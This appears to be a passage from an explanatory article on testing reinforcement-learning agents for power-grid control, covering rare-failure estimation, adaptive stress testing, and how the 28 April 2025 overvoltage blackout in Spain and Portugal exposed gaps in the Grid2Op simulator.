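The L2RPN opponent caused outages more often than they occur on a real grid, but the organisers never weighted the results back to real frequencies, because they wanted to rank agents and didn't need a yearly failure rate. Anyone with the agents' records and a real outage history could calculate the weights, since the probability of each attack follows from the published rules and the line loadings at the time.

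The method is weakest at detecting unfamiliar failures. Suppose the agent also fails every time in a second situation that nobody suspected, and that this too accounts for one real outage in 1,000. The true failure rate is then 0.15%. But the evaluator has only 500 tests left for everything except the winter evenings, and there is a 61% chance that none of them includes the second situation. The evaluator would then report 0.05%, a third of the true value, with a narrow margin of error because the known danger had been tested so thoroughly.

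### Searching for failures

Search programs, such as the attackers that Pan and colleagues trained, can look for dangerous situations that the evaluator has not thought of. Those attackers revealed weaknesses but not how often these would matter, because their training did not favor likely failures over unlikely ones.

Adaptive stress testing rewards a search program for finding likely failures. The program chooses a sequence of disturbances and earns a reward for bringing the system close to failure, minus a penalty for each improbable disturbance. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so the best sequence is the most likely one that ends in failure. In the three-line grid, losing line A at the evening peak can black out the city, and so can losing lines B and C within the same hour. If the first has a probability of one in 1,000 and the second one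 in 10 million, the program should report the first.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). They searched for the most likely sequences of events in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, despite a system designed to keep them apart. An engineer can study such a sequence and fix its cause. But the probability of the most likely sequence is not the total failure rate, because many less likely sequences may together be more probable.

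Searching for failures becomes harder as the agent improves, because the search program has fewer failures to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) by learning from weaker versions of the same agent, which fail more often. They trained a model to predict which starting situations lead to failure, used it to choose test cases for the finished agent, and weighted the results as in importance sampling to correct for that choice. In simulated driving and humanoid control, the method found failures and estimated their rate in minutes to hours, while random testing took days. It relies on strong and weak agents failing in similar situations.

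Language model developers face the same problem on a larger scale, because they can test thousands of requests before releasing a model that will receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each test request would produce a particular harmful response. Most of these probabilities are tiny, so the risk after release depends on the few largest. Jones and colleagues found that the largest probability grows predictably with the number of requests, and used this to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

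One could make a similar forecast for a grid agent by recording the highest line loading after each simulated outage and extrapolating to outages more severe than any in the test. The result would need caution near the thermal limit, where the consequences do not grow as smoothly as the loading. If the worst line is at 0.99 of its limit, there is no problem, but at 1.01 it may disconnect and start a cascade. The extrapolation also covers only the kinds of failure already in the data.

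### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

None of these methods can find a failure that the simulator cannot produce. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity, some for up to 16 hours. In the official investigation, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators describe it as the most severe blackout in Europe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

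Overloaded lines cause the cascades in L2RPN. In Spain, voltage rose too high and power stations disconnected to protect their equipment. Each disconnection raised the voltage further.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two periods of oscillation; operators reduce exports and reconnect lines to calm them |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
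| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

The first and last of these disconnections were only 27 seconds apart. An agent that acts every five minutes might have observed a working grid at 12:30 and a blackout at 12:35, so it could have helped only by making the grid safer beforehand.

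### Why the voltage kept rising

Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby. A lightly loaded high-voltage line produces more reactive power than it absorbs, which raises the voltage. UKERC notes that high voltages are most common when the transmission network is lightly loaded, for example on a sunny day when local solar panels supply much of the demand.

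Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. If a solar farm producing 100 MW and absorbing 20 units of reactive power halves its output, it absorbs only 10 units, and the voltage rises. A plant that responded to voltage would absorb more instead. Some conventional power stations, which were supposed to control voltage, also absorbed less than required, according to ENTSO-E.

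The operators could also absorb reactive power with shunt reactors, but they had to switch these by hand. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage down. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected, and the operators had no time to connect the rest.

Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while the usual European limit is 420 kV. Power Magazine reports that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so there was a margin of at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which they could disconnect.

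### Remedies that work in the competition and backfire here

An L2RPN agent would have been poorly prepared for these conditions, because some actions that help against overloads make high voltage worse. Reconnecting a line, which many competition agents did by a fixed rule, usually lowers the loading on the others. In Spain, the operators reconnected lines and reduced exports to damp the oscillations. This worked, but it also left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage, which was still within the permitted range at that point. The 2019 competition score would have counted the lower loadings as an improvement.

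Disconnecting customers can backfire in the same way. It relieves an overloaded line and helps when generation falls short of demand. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the frequency drops. These worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was high voltage. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US research institute EPRI, adds that such schemes can sometimes make high voltage worse.

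Agents in the competitions could not control voltage. According to *Voltage Controler*, a page of the Grid2Op simulator's documentation, a separate controller sets the generators' voltages from prepared data, by default regardless of what the agent does. The page links voltage-related blackouts mainly to low voltage and gives equipment damage as the typical result of high voltage. That view was reasonable, given past experience, when RTE designed the simulator.

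Since version 1.12.2, Grid2Op has had an option that lets an agent set generator voltages. A researcher could use it to test whether an agent keeps voltages within a safe range in ordinary conditions. Such a test would not reproduce the Spanish cascade, because the simulator advances in five-minute steps, does not model oscillations, and has no rule that disconnects a generator when its voltage is too high.

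### Could a better simulator have found it?

More detailed simulators can reproduce such an event once someone knows what to include. Using simulations, the expert panel found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the blackout. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

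Finding the failure beforehand would have been much harder, because the simulator needed facts that nobody had collected. Many power stations had protection settings that differed from the official requirements, and some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A simulation based on the rules would have shown those stations still running. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could not monitor or control most of them.

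Incorrect settings are also a problem in North America, where NERC blames them for 26% of protection system misoperations in 2024. An agent can pass every test in a simulator with perfectly configured protection without ever facing this kind of fault.

The same assessment describes another failure that Grid2Op leaves out. Between 2020 and 2024, North American companies reported 231 incidents in which a control room lost some of its monitoring or control systems for more than 30 minutes. These incidents lasted 77 minutes on average. In one case, an incorrect clock configuration left a company unable to monitor or control its grid at all. An agent in Grid2Op receives a complete observation at every step, so it never has to run the grid without one for about 15 steps, the length of an average incident.

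In the earlier formula, the expected number of blackouts per year is the sum over the listed outages plus an unknown amount for everything outside the simulator. Simulating more weeks makes only the estimate of the first part more precise. Three hundred failure-free years in Grid2Op would put the first part below 0.01 a year, and the unknown part could then easily be larger.

### Learning from near misses

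Operators can gather evidence about what the simulator misses by recording the smaller incidents that come before a blackout. EPRI lists several in Spain. Voltages had repeatedly exceeded their limits, which often disconnected generators and customers. On the morning of the blackout, operators carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage. EPRI notes that such rapid switching can outpace the software that checks a grid's security, which typically runs every five or ten minutes.

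Iberdrola and Endesa, Spanish electricity companies with power stations on the affected grid, paid for EPRI's review, so its emphasis on the grid operator's actions calls for some caution. But UKERC, which had no such connection, also concludes that the conditions "should not have been unexpected or unmanageable". The Spanish grid operator had already identified the lack of voltage control by renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, its summary of the investigation, calls the event the first of its kind. Both descriptions can be true, because the weaknesses were known individually but had not occurred in this combination before.

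Near misses are statistically useful because they are far more common than blackouts. If a grid has 50 unexpected generator disconnections a year and one in 5,000 would lead to a collapse, an operator would wait a century on average for a collapse but would have 50 incidents to examine in the first year. The operator could not work out the one-in-5,000 figure from those incidents, but could find a wrong protection setting or a plant that raises the voltage when it should lower it. The expert panel recommends that operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation and develop indicators that warn of rapid voltage changes. Evaluators could add the faults found this way to the simulator and test the agent against them.
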